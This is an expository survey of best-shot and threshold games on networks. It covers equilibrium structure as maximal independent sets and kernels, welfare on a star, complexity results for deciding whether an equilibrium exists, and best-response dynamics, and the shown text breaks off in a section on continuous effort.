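# Best-shot and supermodular games on networks: equilibrium, stability and welfare

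## The two games and the vocabulary they need

In a network game, each player's payoff depends on their own action and on the actions of the players they are linked to. For example, a farmer learns from trials in the next field, and a person choosing a messaging service cares much more about which service their friends use than which one strangers use.

Much of the literature concerns two opposite cases. In the best-shot game, one contributor is enough for a whole neighbourhood, so each player would rather have a neighbour contribute. In a supermodular game, an action becomes more attractive as neighbours do more of it, so players tend to act alike. The same network can therefore produce very different behaviour under the two games, and five players are enough to show the difference.

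### Players, links and equilibrium

A network consists of n players and links between some pairs of them. Two players who share a link are neighbours, and a player's degree is the number of neighbours they have. Links run both ways, so each of two linked players is the other's neighbour.

The usual way to represent a network of n players is an adjacency matrix, an n-by-n table of zeros and ones. The entry gᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is 1 if players i and j share a link and 0 if they do not. The diagonal entries are all 0 because no player is their own neighbour, and the sum of row i is the degree of player i. If xⱼ is the action of player j, the sum of gᵢⱼxⱼ over all j is the total of the actions of player i's neighbours.

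Players know the network and the payoffs, and they choose their actions at the same time. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) make the same assumptions in their survey of the field, *Games Played on Networks*. A player's best response is the action that gives the highest payoff against the neighbours' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the others, so no player could gain by changing only their own action.

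Equilibrium here means an equilibrium in pure strategies, in which each player chooses a single action without randomising. *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) uses the same convention. A game with finitely many players and actions always has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but it may have none in pure strategies. Whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists depends on the kind of game and sometimes on the network.

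### Strategic substitutes and strategic complements

What separates the two kinds of game is how a neighbour's action changes a player's incentive. Suppose a player compares a higher action x′ with a lower action x, and write u(x, y) for the payoff when the player chooses x and the neighbours choose the list of actions y. The gain from going higher is u(x′, y) − u(x, y). Now let some neighbours raise their actions, so that y becomes y′. The game has strategic complements if the gain never shrinks:

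u(x′, y′) − u(x, y′) ≥ u(x′, y) − u(x, y).

This property has the name increasing differences. The game has strategic substitutes, or decreasing differences, if the inequality runs the other way:

u(x′, y′) − u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) − u(x, y).

Both conditions must hold for every player and for every such pair of actions and lists.

With only two actions, 0 and 1, the test becomes simpler. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, measures how much a player's gain from playing 1 instead of 0 changes when one neighbour switches from 0 to 1 and the others don't change. If that change is never negative, actions are complements, and if it is never positive, they are substitutes. The effect can differ between the two directions of a link, so one player may respond strongly to a neighbour who hardly responds in return.

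The terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" come from a 1985 article on oligopoly by Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer, and the textbook examples still involve firms. When firms compete by setting prices, a rival's higher price usually makes it more profitable to raise one's own, so prices are complements. When they compete by choosing quantities, a rival's larger output usually makes it less profitable to expand, so quantities are substitutes. The standard examples on networks are different. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) gives coordination games as the prime example of complements and public goods games as that of substitutes.

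These definitions do not depend on whether players benefit from what their neighbours do. A game has positive externalities if a player's payoff never falls when neighbours choose higher actions. Both of the games below have this property, but they differ in whether a neighbour's higher action makes the player want to do more or less.

### The best-shot game

The name "best-shot" goes back to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who asked in 1983 how individual contributions to a public good combine into the amount available to everyone. The standard theory added them up, but Hirshleifer considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original article, wrote this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution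 and X is the amount available. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets the amount, so X = max xᵢ, and every smaller contribution is wasted.

Contributions are complements under the weakest-link rule, because a person's contribution is useless unless the others match it. They are substitutes under the best-shot rule, because a person's contribution is useless once somebody else has contributed as much. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected free riding to be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule.

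Hirshleifer's rules applied to a whole community. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006), in *Network Games*, put the best-shot game on a network, where a contribution reaches the contributor and the contributor's neighbours and goes no further. Each player either contributes (action 1) or does not (action 0). A player gets a benefit of 1 if at least one person among the player and the neighbours contributes. Contributing costs c, a number strictly between 0 and 1. The payoff is then

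- 1 − c for a player who contributes,
- 1 for a player who does not contribute but has a neighbour who does,
- 0 for a player who does not contribute and has no neighbour who does.

A second contribution in the neighbourhood adds no benefit. If no neighbour contributes, a player gets 1 − c from contributing and 0 from not contributing, so the best response is to contribute, because c is less than 1. If at least one neighbour contributes, the player gets 1 − c from contributing and 1 from not contributing, so the best response is not to contribute. A player who provides the good is a contributor, and one who relies on a neighbour's contribution is a free rider.

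The game has strategic substitutes because a player gains less from contributing when a neighbour contributes. The gain is 1 − c if no neighbour contributes and −c if at least one does, so contributors beyond the first don't change it.

The usual illustration is shared learning, where one farmer bears the cost of trying a new crop and the neighbours watch the result for free. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) studied this in survey data that followed rural Indian households as they adopted the high-yielding seeds of the Green Revolution. Both a farmer's own experience and that of neighbours made the seeds significantly more profitable, but farmers did not fully count the village's gain from learning when they decided whether to adopt. The best-shot game simplifies this case, because profits in the Indian data rose as experience accumulated, whereas in the game a single trial teaches everything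 there is to know. The game fits more closely when the good is all or nothing, as in Jackson and Zenou's example of a book or tool that one person buys and lends out.

### Supermodular games and the threshold game

A supermodular game is a game with strategic complements and enough order in the actions to make the idea of "higher" precise. Donald Topkis introduced the class in 1979. The definition in Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, has four parts:

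- Each player's actions form a complete lattice, which means that any collection of them has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound within the set.
- Payoffs have a finite upper bound and satisfy a mild continuity condition.
- If an action has several components, such as hours worked and money spent, raising one component never lowers the gain from raising another.
- Payoffs have increasing differences in the player's own action and the actions of the others.

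Most of these conditions hold automatically in the simpler games on networks. If each player picks one number from a finite list, the list is a complete lattice, the continuity condition always holds, and there is only one component to raise. Only the last condition, strategic complements, still needs to be checked. For continuous actions and smooth payoffs, Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, state it as the requirement that the cross-derivative of a player's payoff with respect to the player's own action and any other player's action is never negative. On a network, this cross-derivative is zero when the other player is not a neighbour.

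Whether a game is supermodular can depend on how the model orders each player's actions. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of an arms race that lasts several periods. The game is supermodular if the model orders each country's choices by its stock of weapons in each period, but not if it orders them by the country's investment in new weapons in each period.

The simplest supermodular game on a network is a threshold game. Each player acts (1) or does not act (0). A player who does not act gets 0. A player who acts gets

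a × (number of active neighbours) − c,

where a and c are positive numbers: a is the value of each active neighbour and c is again the cost. Every neighbour who becomes active raises the gain from acting by a, so actions are complements. The player acts as soon as the number of active neighbours exceeds c/a. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, for instance, one active neighbour is enough, while with a = 1 and c = 1.5 a player needs two. (If the number equals c/a exactly, the player is indifferent. The examples below leave that case out.)

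Some threshold games use the share of active neighbours instead of the number. In the majority game, which Jackson and Zenou use as their main example of complements, a player prefers to act if more than half of the neighbours do. Gaining an inactive neighbour does not affect a player's choice when the threshold is a number, but when it is a share, the active share falls and the player may stop acting.

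Compatible technology is the standard setting. Milgrom and Roberts observe that as more people join a communication system or more manufacturers adopt an interface standard, the return to others from doing the same often rises. In *The Adoption of Network Goods*, Björkegren studied the spread of mobile phones in Rwanda, using data that showed the links between subscribers and covered nearly the entire network over four and a half years of expansion. In Björkegren's model, the value of a phone comes from using it, so it depends on which of a person's own contacts have one, as well as on coverage and prices.

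### Both games on a star

One example is a network of five players in which a hub is linked to each of four leaves, and the leaves have no links to one another. The hub has degree 4 and each leaf has degree 1. In the adjacency matrix, the hub's row is 0 1 1 1 1 and each leaf's row is 1 0 0 0 0.

In the best-shot game, if the hub contributes, each leaf free rides, so the hub has no contributing neighbour and wants to contribute. If the hub does not contribute, each leaf has no contributing neighbour and so contributes, which lets the hub free ride. There are therefore exactly two equilibria, one in which only the hub contributes and one in which only the four leaves do. Galeotti and colleagues use the star to show that even the simplest networks have several equilibria, and that players with more links may either contribute or free ride. In both equilibria the contributors form a maximal independent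 set, meaning that no two of them are linked and that every other player is linked to at least one of them.

The equilibria of the threshold game on the same star depend on how many active neighbours a player needs in order to act. If one is enough (a greater than c), there are again two equilibria, one in which everybody acts and one in which nobody does. When the hub acts, every leaf wants to act, and the hub, with four active neighbours, wants to continue. When the hub does not act, no leaf does, and the hub has no reason to start. Every player's action is higher in the first equilibrium than in the second. Supermodular games always have a highest and a lowest equilibrium in this sense, although the two may coincide.

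They do coincide when a player needs two active neighbours (c between a and 2a). A leaf has only one neighbour, so it never acts. The hub's neighbours are all leaves, so it never acts either. In the only equilibrium, nobody acts.

This result depends on the star network as well as on the payoffs. Galeotti and colleagues also assume that one active neighbour is too few to make acting worthwhile, but their network has seven players in two separate groups, one of three and one of four, with links between all members of the same group. If two active neighbours are enough, either group can act while the other does not.

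### Welfare

We compare equilibria by their welfare, which is the sum of all players' payoffs unless we name another measure. Welfare on the star is as follows.

| Game | Equilibrium | Hub's payoff | Each leaf's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | Hub contributes alone | 1 − c | 1 | 5 − c |
| Best-shot | All leaves contribute | 1 | 1 − c | 5 − 4c |
| Threshold, one active neighbour is enough | Nobody acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
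| Threshold, one active neighbour is enough | Everybody acts | 4a − c | a − c | 8a − 5c |
| Threshold, two active neighbours needed | Nobody acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the best-shot game all five players enjoy the good in either equilibrium, so welfare differs only by 3c, the cost of three unnecessary contributions. The hub prefers the equilibrium in which the leaves contribute, and the leaves prefer the one in which the hub does. In the threshold game where one active neighbour is enough, all players prefer the same equilibrium, because everyone is better off when everyone acts.

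When players need two active neighbours to gain from acting, the total payoff can be higher than in equilibrium even though some players lose. Let a = 1 and c = 1.5. If all five players acted, the hub would get 2.5 and each leaf −0.5, for a total of 0.5. The equilibrium total is zero, but each leaf would stop acting to avoid its loss.

The star also suggests why stability matters in addition to existence and welfare. In the threshold game where one active neighbour is enough, one leaf acting by mistake can move the network from the equilibrium in which nobody acts to the one in which everybody does. If that leaf reconsiders before the hub, it goes back to doing nothing. If the hub reconsiders first, it has an active neighbour, so it starts to act and the other leaves follow.

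For each game on any network, we want to know which equilibria exist, which of them last when players revise their choices and sometimes make mistakes, and how much each is worth to the players compared with the other equilibria and with the best the group could achieve.

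## Which players contribute in a best-shot equilibrium

In both equilibria on the star, the contributors form a maximal independent set. The same is true of every equilibrium on every network with two-way links. Conversely, any maximal independent set is the set of contributors in some equilibrium. Bramoullé and Kranton proved this in 2007 for a related game in which players choose how much effort to make. The proof for the best-shot game is short.

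Suppose first that the players are in equilibrium. No two contributors are neighbours, because either could stop contributing, use the other's contribution and save c. The contributors therefore form an independent set. Every free rider has a contributing neighbour, because a free rider without one gets 0 and could get 1 − c by contributing. The set is therefore maximal, since adding any free rider would put two neighbours in it.

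For any maximal independent set S, there is an equilibrium in which the members of S contribute and everyone else free rides. A member of S has no neighbour in S, so the best response is to contribute. Each player outside S must have a neighbour in S, since otherwise adding that player would give a larger independent set. Because that neighbour contributes, the player's best response is to free ride.

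Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2011), in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*, split the condition into two parts. The contributors must be an independent set, meaning that no two of them are linked, which limits how many there can be. They must also be a dominating set, meaning that everyone is in the set or linked to someone in it, so there can't be too few. Neither part depends on the cost c, so the equilibria are the same for every c between 0 and 1.

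### Why an equilibrium always exists

A simple procedure finds an equilibrium on any network with two-way links. It makes any one player a contributor, removes that player and all their neighbours from the network, and repeats with the remaining players until nobody is left. No two contributors are linked, because each step removes all of the new contributor's remaining neighbours. Everyone else has a neighbour who contributes and can free ride.

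On a line of four players, numbered 1 to 4, picking player 1 as the first contributor removes players 1 and 2, so the second contributor is either 3 or 4. Picking player 2 first removes players 1, 2 and 3, so player 4 is the other contributor. The line has exactly three equilibria, with contributors 1 and 3, 1 and 4, or 2 and 4.

The procedure can start with any player, so every player contributes in at least one equilibrium. If two players are linked, starting with one gives a different equilibrium from starting with the other, so the equilibrium is unique only when the network has no links. The procedure is fast, but it gives no control over the number of contributors, and finding an equilibrium with the fewest contributors is hard.

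### How many equilibria there are

The number of equilibria and the number of contributors in them both depend on the pattern of links.

| Network of n players | Number of equilibria | Number of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone linked to everyone) | n | 1 |
| Star | 2 | 1 or n − 1 |
| Complete bipartite, with sides of a and b players | 2 | a or b |
| Cycle | grows exponentially with n | between n/3 and n/2 |
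| Separate triangles | 3^(n/3) | n/3 |

In a complete bipartite network, the players are split into two sides, and each player is linked to everyone on the other side and no one on their own. *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game* (Boncinelli and Pin, 2010) gives an example with five commuters. Ann and Eve each know Bob, Cindy and Dan, but not each other, and Bob, Cindy and Dan do not know one another. Anyone who drives offers friends a lift. If Ann drives, Bob, Cindy and Dan do not, so Eve has nobody to ride with and must drive too. In equilibrium, either only Ann and Eve drive or only Bob, Cindy and Dan do.

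On a cycle, either one or two free riders sit between each contributor and the next. If there were none, two contributors would be neighbours, and if there were three, the middle one would not have the good. A cycle of six players has five equilibria. Every other player contributes in two of them, and two players on opposite sides contribute in the other three. For longer cycles, the number of equilibria with n players is the number with n − 2 plus the number with n − 3, so it grows by about 32% with each extra player.

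A network of n players has at most 3^(n/3) equilibria. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009), in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, take this bound from a 1965 result by John Moon and Leo Moser. A network of separate triangles reaches the bound, because one player contributes in each triangle, and it can be any of the three regardless of who contributes in the other triangles. If the network contains no triangles, the bound falls to 2^(n/2), which a network of separate linked pairs reaches.

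Networks between these extremes can have many equilibria, with quite different numbers of contributors. The table shows how many equilibria have each number of contributors in three networks of 20 players, who have four links on average. In two of the networks, every player has exactly four links. The third is scale-free, which means that a few players have many links and most have few.

| Network | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Total |
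|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four links each (Boncinelli and Pin) | 1 | 17 | 81 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 132 |
| Four links each (Dall'Asta and colleagues) | 2 | 25 | 58 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| Scale-free, four links on average (Dall'Asta and colleagues) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 48 |

When everyone has four links, each contributor serves at most five people, including themselves, so 20 players need at least four contributors. Both equal-degree networks have equilibria with this minimum. The scale-free network has fewer equilibria, but the number of contributors varies more, from 4 to 12. It can have many contributors when the best-connected players free ride and the many players with few links have to contribute.

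The best-connected players do not necessarily contribute in the equilibrium with the fewest contributors. In one of the scale-free network's equilibria with four contributors, a player with ten links free rides, while two of the contributors have only three links each. Dall'Asta and colleagues found these equilibria by checking all 2^20 (about a million) combinations of actions. Other networks they generated by the same random processes had completely different distributions, so the table shows what can happen rather than what is typical.

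### Large random networks

Checking every combination of contributors is impossible for large networks, because the number of combinations doubles with each player. In their 2009 paper, Dall'Asta and colleagues instead used the cavity method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, to estimate how many equilibria have a given share ρ of players contributing. On a large random network with n players, this number is roughly e^(n·s(ρ)), where s(ρ) depends on ρ and the number of links, so it grows exponentially with n wherever s(ρ) is positive. Equilibria exist only between a minimum and a maximum share of contributors.

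| Links per player | Share contributing, if everyone has the same number of links | Share contributing, if links form independently at random with this average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.4% to 45.8% | 30.1% to 56.1% |
| 4 | 22.3% to 41.9% | 24.4% to 50.4% |
| 10 | 12.7% to 28.7% | 12.9% to 33.1% |

Networks with more links have fewer contributors because each contributor serves more people. When players differ in how many links they have, the range of possible contributor shares widens, mostly at the top. The small networks in which each player has four links fit this pattern fairly well, with 4 to 8 contributors among 20 players (20% to 40%).

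The upper limits are less certain than the lower ones. For networks where everyone has four links, the equations stop converging above a share of 38.1%, so the figure of 41.9% is an extrapolation. A cruder counting argument puts the limits between 20% and 57.8%. Simple procedures like the one above almost always end near the share at which equilibria are most numerous, and the rare equilibria at either end of the range are much harder to find.

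### When players randomise

A complete network has n equilibria that differ only in who contributes, and nothing in the game singles out one player. If the players cannot agree on who should contribute, each may contribute with some probability.

On any network, a player is willing to randomise between contributing and not contributing only if the probability that no neighbour contributes equals c (Do Dinh and Hollender, 2024, *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games*). A player who contributes gets 1 − c for certain. A player who does not contribute gets 1 if at least one neighbour contributes and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is 1 minus the probability that no neighbour contributes. The condition follows because a player randomises only if the two payoffs are equal.

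On a complete network, let every player contribute with the same probability q. Each player has n − 1 neighbours, so

(1 − q)^(n−1) = c, which gives q = 1 − c^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that nobody contributes is

(1 − q)^n = c^(n/(n−1)).

As n grows, the exponent n/(n − 1) falls towards 1, so the probability that nobody contributes rises towards c, because c is less than 1. With c = 0.5 and two players, each contributes 50% of the time, and nobody contributes 25% of the time. With five players, each contributes 16% of the time, and nobody contributes 42% of the time. With twenty players, each contributes 3.6% of the time, and nobody contributes 48% of the time.

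A larger group is more likely to end up without the good, even though any one member could provide it for everybody. This is because each player must be indifferent between contributing and not contributing, so the chance that none of the others contributes must equal c, however many others there are. Each player therefore contributes less often as the group grows. Every player's expected payoff is 1 − c, the same as from contributing for certain, so on average nobody gains from the chance to free ride.

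There are also equilibria in which only k of the players randomise, each contributing with probability 1 − c^(1/(k−1)), and the rest never contribute. The same reasoning works on any network in which everyone has d neighbours, with each player contributing with probability q = 1 − c^(1/d).

### One-way links

One player may benefit from another's contribution without the reverse being true. A city benefits from cleaner air upwind but not downwind. A driver can pick up a colleague who lives on the way to work, but the colleague would have to make a detour to pick up the driver. Let an arrow from i to j mean that j can use i's contribution. A player then wants to contribute exactly when no player with an arrow to them contributes.

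A best-shot game with one-way links may have no pure equilibrium, even with only three players. Suppose x serves y, y serves z, and z serves x. If nobody contributed, everyone would want to, so at least one player must contribute. Let that player be x. Then y free rides, which leaves z without the good, so z contributes. But then x prefers to stop. The same problem arises on any one-way cycle with an odd number of players and no other links, because contributors and free riders would have to alternate around the cycle, which requires an even number. If the players can randomise, there is an equilibrium in which each contributes with probability 1 − c.

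The one-way counterpart of a maximal independent set is a kernel, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944 in their work on cooperative games. A kernel is a set of players with no arrows between them such that everyone outside the set receives an arrow from someone inside it. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the contributors in a specialised equilibrium, in which each player makes the full effort or none, are exactly the members of a kernel. Players in that paper choose a continuous level of effort, but their best responses in specialised equilibria match those of the best-shot game. The proof is the same as for two-way links, with arrows in place of links.

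This connection lets Huang and colleagues apply older theorems about kernels. Moses Richardson proved in 1946 that a kernel exists whenever the network has no odd directed cycle, meaning that no route along the arrows returns to its start after passing through an odd number of players. If there are no directed cycles, the equilibrium is also unique. At least one player then receives no arrow and has to contribute. The players served by that contributor free ride. After removing all of them, the same argument applies to the players who remain, so every choice is forced.

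Richardson's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-player cycle, adding an arrow from y back to x creates an equilibrium in which only y contributes and serves both of the others, even though the odd cycle remains. Making one-way links two-way can therefore create equilibria, and Huang and colleagues also prove that it never destroys one. Contributors have no arrows between them, so adding the reverse of existing arrows cannot link two of them, and every free rider keeps the contributor they had before.

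Huang and colleagues also cite a 1990 theorem by Wenceslas Fernandez de la Vega on random networks. If each possible arrow is present with the same fixed probability, the chance that an equilibrium exists approaches 1 as the number of players grows. With a fixed probability, the average number of arrows per player grows in proportion to the number of players, so the theorem does not cover large networks in which players have only a few arrows each.

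### How hard it is to find out

No fast method is known for deciding whether a given one-way network has an equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, as Václav Chvátal had shown for kernels in 1973. A proposed equilibrium is easy to check, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also lead to fast methods for a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

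In their proof, Papadimitriou and Peng build a network that has an equilibrium exactly when a logical formula can be true. The formula has many clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold. For each variable, the network has two players with arrows to each other. Exactly one of them contributes, and which one determines whether the variable is true or false. A chain of arrows carries this choice to the clauses.

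In each clause, three players representing the statements have arrows to a fourth, who contributes only if none of them does. The fourth has an arrow to a fifth, who therefore contributes only if at least one of the three does. The fifth has an arrow into a one-way cycle of three more players. As shown above, such a cycle has no equilibrium on its own, but it does have one if an outside contributor serves any of its members. An equilibrium therefore exists only if every clause holds. The construction works even when no player has more than three incoming or three outgoing arrows, so the difficulty does not depend on players having many links.

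If players may randomise, an equilibrium always exists, but Papadimitriou and Peng showed that finding one is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a mixed equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. Do Dinh and Hollender proved that it is also PPAD-hard to find an approximate equilibrium, in which players use only actions whose expected payoff is within ε of the best, for every ε below the smaller of c and 1 − c. For larger ε, or at that threshold, the problem is trivial because either everyone contributing or nobody contributing is then an approximate equilibrium.

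Their proof needs players with more and more incoming arrows as ε approaches that limit, and they asked whether better approximations are possible when the number of links is bounded. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) found better guarantees for networks in which players have few incoming arrows. For networks that resemble trees, Papadimitriou and Peng gave fast methods that find an equilibrium or come arbitrarily close to one.

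### When one contributor is not enough

A second or third contribution often still helps, as with vaccination or reporting crimes. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) studies a general version of the game with two-way links. Player i gets a benefit that depends on how many of i and i's neighbours contribute, and pays a cost cᵢ for contributing. An extra contributor never reduces the benefit, but the amount each one adds can rise or fall as the number of contributors grows.

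This general game may have no pure equilibrium even with two players. Suppose A wants to contribute if and only if B does, while B wants to contribute if and only if A does not. Whatever they choose, one of them wants to switch.

A game can lack a pure equilibrium even when all players have the same benefit function. Another version of *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* describes such a game, with three players in a line who differ only in their costs. For example, suppose the first contribution in a neighbourhood adds 1, the second adds 2 and the third adds nothing. The player at one end has a cost of 0.5 and always contributes. The middle player has a cost of 1 and, because the first player contributes, does so only if the player at the other end does not. That third player has a cost of 1.5 and contributes only if the middle player does. The middle and third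 players are in the same position as A and B.

Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Their first proof contained an error, which Yang and Wang (2020) pointed out and repaired in *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games*. The corrected version by Yu and colleagues takes a network of best-shot players and adds a player, t, who is linked to everybody and contributes only if at least 1 but fewer than k others do. If t contributed, everyone else would free ride, and t would then stop. So t does not contribute in any equilibrium, and the others play the best-shot game among themselves. At least k of them must contribute, or t would contribute too. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original network has an independent set of at least k players, which is NP-complete to decide.

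The difficulty here comes from t, who wants some contributors but not too many. Needing more than one contributor does not cause it on its own. In *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, Klimm and Stahlberg (2023) proved that a pure equilibrium always exists when each player i wants to contribute whenever fewer than kᵢ of their neighbours do. The value of kᵢ can differ between players, and the best-shot game is the case in which every kᵢ is 1.

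The payoffs in their proof lead to a short argument that an equilibrium exists. The score of a set of contributors is the sum of kᵢ − ½ over its members, minus the number of links between them. If player i starts to contribute, the score changes by kᵢ − ½ minus the number of i's contributing neighbours. This change is positive exactly when fewer than kᵢ neighbours contribute, which is when i wants to contribute. Nobody wants to change at a set with the highest score, so that set is an equilibrium. The argument needs two-way links because each link has to count equally for both of its players.

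An equilibrium may not exist when players stop wanting to contribute and then want to again as more of their neighbours contribute. *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs* (Gilboa and Nisan, 2022) studies identical players who are never indifferent, and shows that for several rules of this kind, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete. One rule it left open is to contribute when exactly zero or two neighbours do. *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games* (Gilboa, 2023) shows that this rule has no equilibrium on a chain of four triangles in which each triangle shares one player with the next.

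Gilboa then proved that the problem is NP-complete for every such rule, provided that players never contribute once enough of their neighbours do. Klimm and Stahlberg independently proved this for the zero-or-two rule and similar rules. Papadimitriou and Peng obtained results for networks with one-way links.

| A player contributes when | Two-way links | One-way links |
|---|---|---|
| no neighbour does (best-shot) | equilibrium always exists | NP-complete to decide |
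| fewer than k neighbours do (k at least 2) | equilibrium always exists | NP-complete to decide |
| exactly zero or two neighbours do | NP-complete to decide | NP-complete to decide |
| an even number of neighbours does | fast to decide | fast to decide |

The even-number rule is easy because it turns the problem into a system of linear equations, which standard elimination solves.

Restricting the network also makes the problem easier. For the general game with two-way links, Yu and colleagues give fast methods for complete networks and trees, and Yang and Wang extend these to networks that are close enough to trees. On a complete network, a pure equilibrium always exists if all players have the same benefit function, even if their costs differ.

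### When contributors can serve only some neighbours

In the best-shot game, a contributor serves every neighbour, but a car has limited seats and a streaming account has limited users. *Netflix Games* (Gerke, Gutin and colleagues, 2019) gives each player a capacity. A contributor serves that many neighbours of their choice, or all of them if they have fewer. Which neighbours they choose does not affect their own payoff. When links are two-way, every network has a pure equilibrium whatever the capacities, and the paper's proof includes a fast method for finding one.

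Limited capacity can remove equilibria. Suppose that each player on a star with four leaves can serve at most three others. If the hub contributes, it leaves one leaf unserved, so that leaf contributes too. The leaf's only neighbour is the hub, so it serves the hub, which then stops contributing. In every equilibrium, therefore, the four leaves contribute and the hub does not, whereas in the ordinary best-shot game every player contributes in some equilibrium.

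More capacity can also make things worse by raising the smallest number of contributors possible in equilibrium. Take two linked hubs, each with three leaves of its own. If everyone can serve three others, there is an equilibrium in which only the hubs contribute, each serving its own leaves. If capacity rises to four, each hub must also serve the other, so each would rather stop contributing. That equilibrium disappears, and every remaining one has at least four contributors. Gerke and colleagues found that this effect is limited, since the smallest number of contributors in equilibrium at a higher capacity never exceeds the largest number at a lower capacity.

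Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, study networks with one-way links in which each player can share with only a limited number of neighbours. A pure equilibrium may not exist in these networks. For example, the directed three-player cycle has none, and the sharing limit is not the cause, because each player there has only one neighbour to serve. A pure equilibrium always exists if the network has no directed cycles or is bipartite.

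When each contributor can serve only one other player, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general. The problem becomes easy if every player can reach every other by following the arrows. An equilibrium then exists exactly when the network contains an even-sized group whose members can all reach one another without leaving the group. For any capacity of two or more, the problem is NP-complete even on such networks.

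When players can randomise and each has capacity one, an equilibrium is easy to find on every network. Deligkas and colleagues fix one person for each player to serve, if the player has anyone to serve, and ignore all other arrows. A player whom nobody would serve contributes, and the person served by that player free rides. They remove both players and repeat until only separate one-way cycles remain, where everyone contributes with probability 1 − c. For capacities of two or more, finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard, because Do Dinh and Hollender's construction works even when no player has more than two people to serve.

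## Which best-shot equilibria survive small changes and mistakes

The many equilibria of a best-shot game can differ in whether they survive a disturbance, such as a car that won't start or a farmer who puts a little less work into a trial. Which ones survive depends on how players revise their actions and on the kind of disturbance.

### Revising one at a time

Suppose players take turns, and each one switches to the best response to the neighbours' current actions. From any starting point, each player then changes action at most twice, because a player who starts contributing never stops. A player starts only when no neighbour contributes. From then on, no neighbour has a reason to start, so the player has no reason to stop.

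With n players, there are therefore at most 2n changes. *Efficient equilibria in a public goods game* (Komarovsky, Levit and colleagues, 2016) also finds that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of players. *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) proves that if everybody gets one turn per round, two rounds are enough to reach equilibrium, whatever the order of turns. After the first round no two contributors are neighbours, because the one who moved later would have seen the other contributing and not contributed. In the second round nobody stops, and any non-contributor who still has no contributing neighbour starts.

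Komarovsky and colleagues also showed that this is a potential game, which means that some function of everybody's actions rises whenever a player makes a profitable change. One such function is

Φ = (number of contributors) − 2 × (number of links between contributors).

Φ is twice the score used earlier to show that an equilibrium always exists, when every kᵢ equals 1. On a line of four players who all contribute, Φ is 4 − 6 = −2. If player 2 stops, Φ rises to 1, and if player 3 then stops, it rises to 2. Only players 1 and 4 still contribute, and nobody wants to change.

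In equilibrium no two contributors are linked, so Φ is the number of contributors. It is highest at the equilibria where the contributors form a maximum independent set.

Convergence can fail if neighbours revise at the same moment. Suppose two linked players both start out not contributing. Both respond by contributing, then both stop because the other is contributing, and the cycle repeats forever. Boncinelli and Pin avoid this by letting each player revise in any period with a probability β between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The cycle ends as soon as only one player revises, which happens with probability 2β(1 − β) per period. With β = 0.5, that takes two periods on average. Boncinelli and Pin prove that this process ends in an equilibrium on any network.

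### How far one switch reaches

A single switch disturbs only a small part of the network. If one contributor in an equilibrium stops by mistake, only that player and any neighbours who had no other contributing neighbour now want to start. Everyone further away still has the contributor they had before, so nobody beyond the player's neighbours ever changes.

If a free rider starts contributing by mistake instead, the effects can reach one link further. The free rider's contributing neighbours may stop, and people who relied on them may then have to start. On the line of four with players 1 and 3 contributing, suppose player 2 starts and keeps contributing. Players 1 and 3 stop, so player 4 has to start. On any network, the disturbance ends there, because the people who start two links away have no contributing neighbours left who could stop in response.

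Dall'Asta and colleagues proved this two-link limit and showed that a series of such forced starts can lead from any equilibrium to any other. Each step makes one person contribute who does so in the target equilibrium but not in the current one, and the neighbours then adjust. No two contributors in the target equilibrium are linked, so later steps never undo earlier ones.

### Small changes in effort

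Contributing is often a matter of degree, since a farmer can run a larger or a smaller trial. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, studied a version of the game in which each player i chooses an effort eᵢ of zero or more. The payoff is

b(eᵢ + total effort of i's neighbours) − c·eᵢ,

where c is now the cost per unit of effort. The benefit b rises with total effort, but each further unit adds less than the one before. Efforts are perfect substitutes, meaning that a neighbour's unit is worth exactly as much to a player as the player's own.

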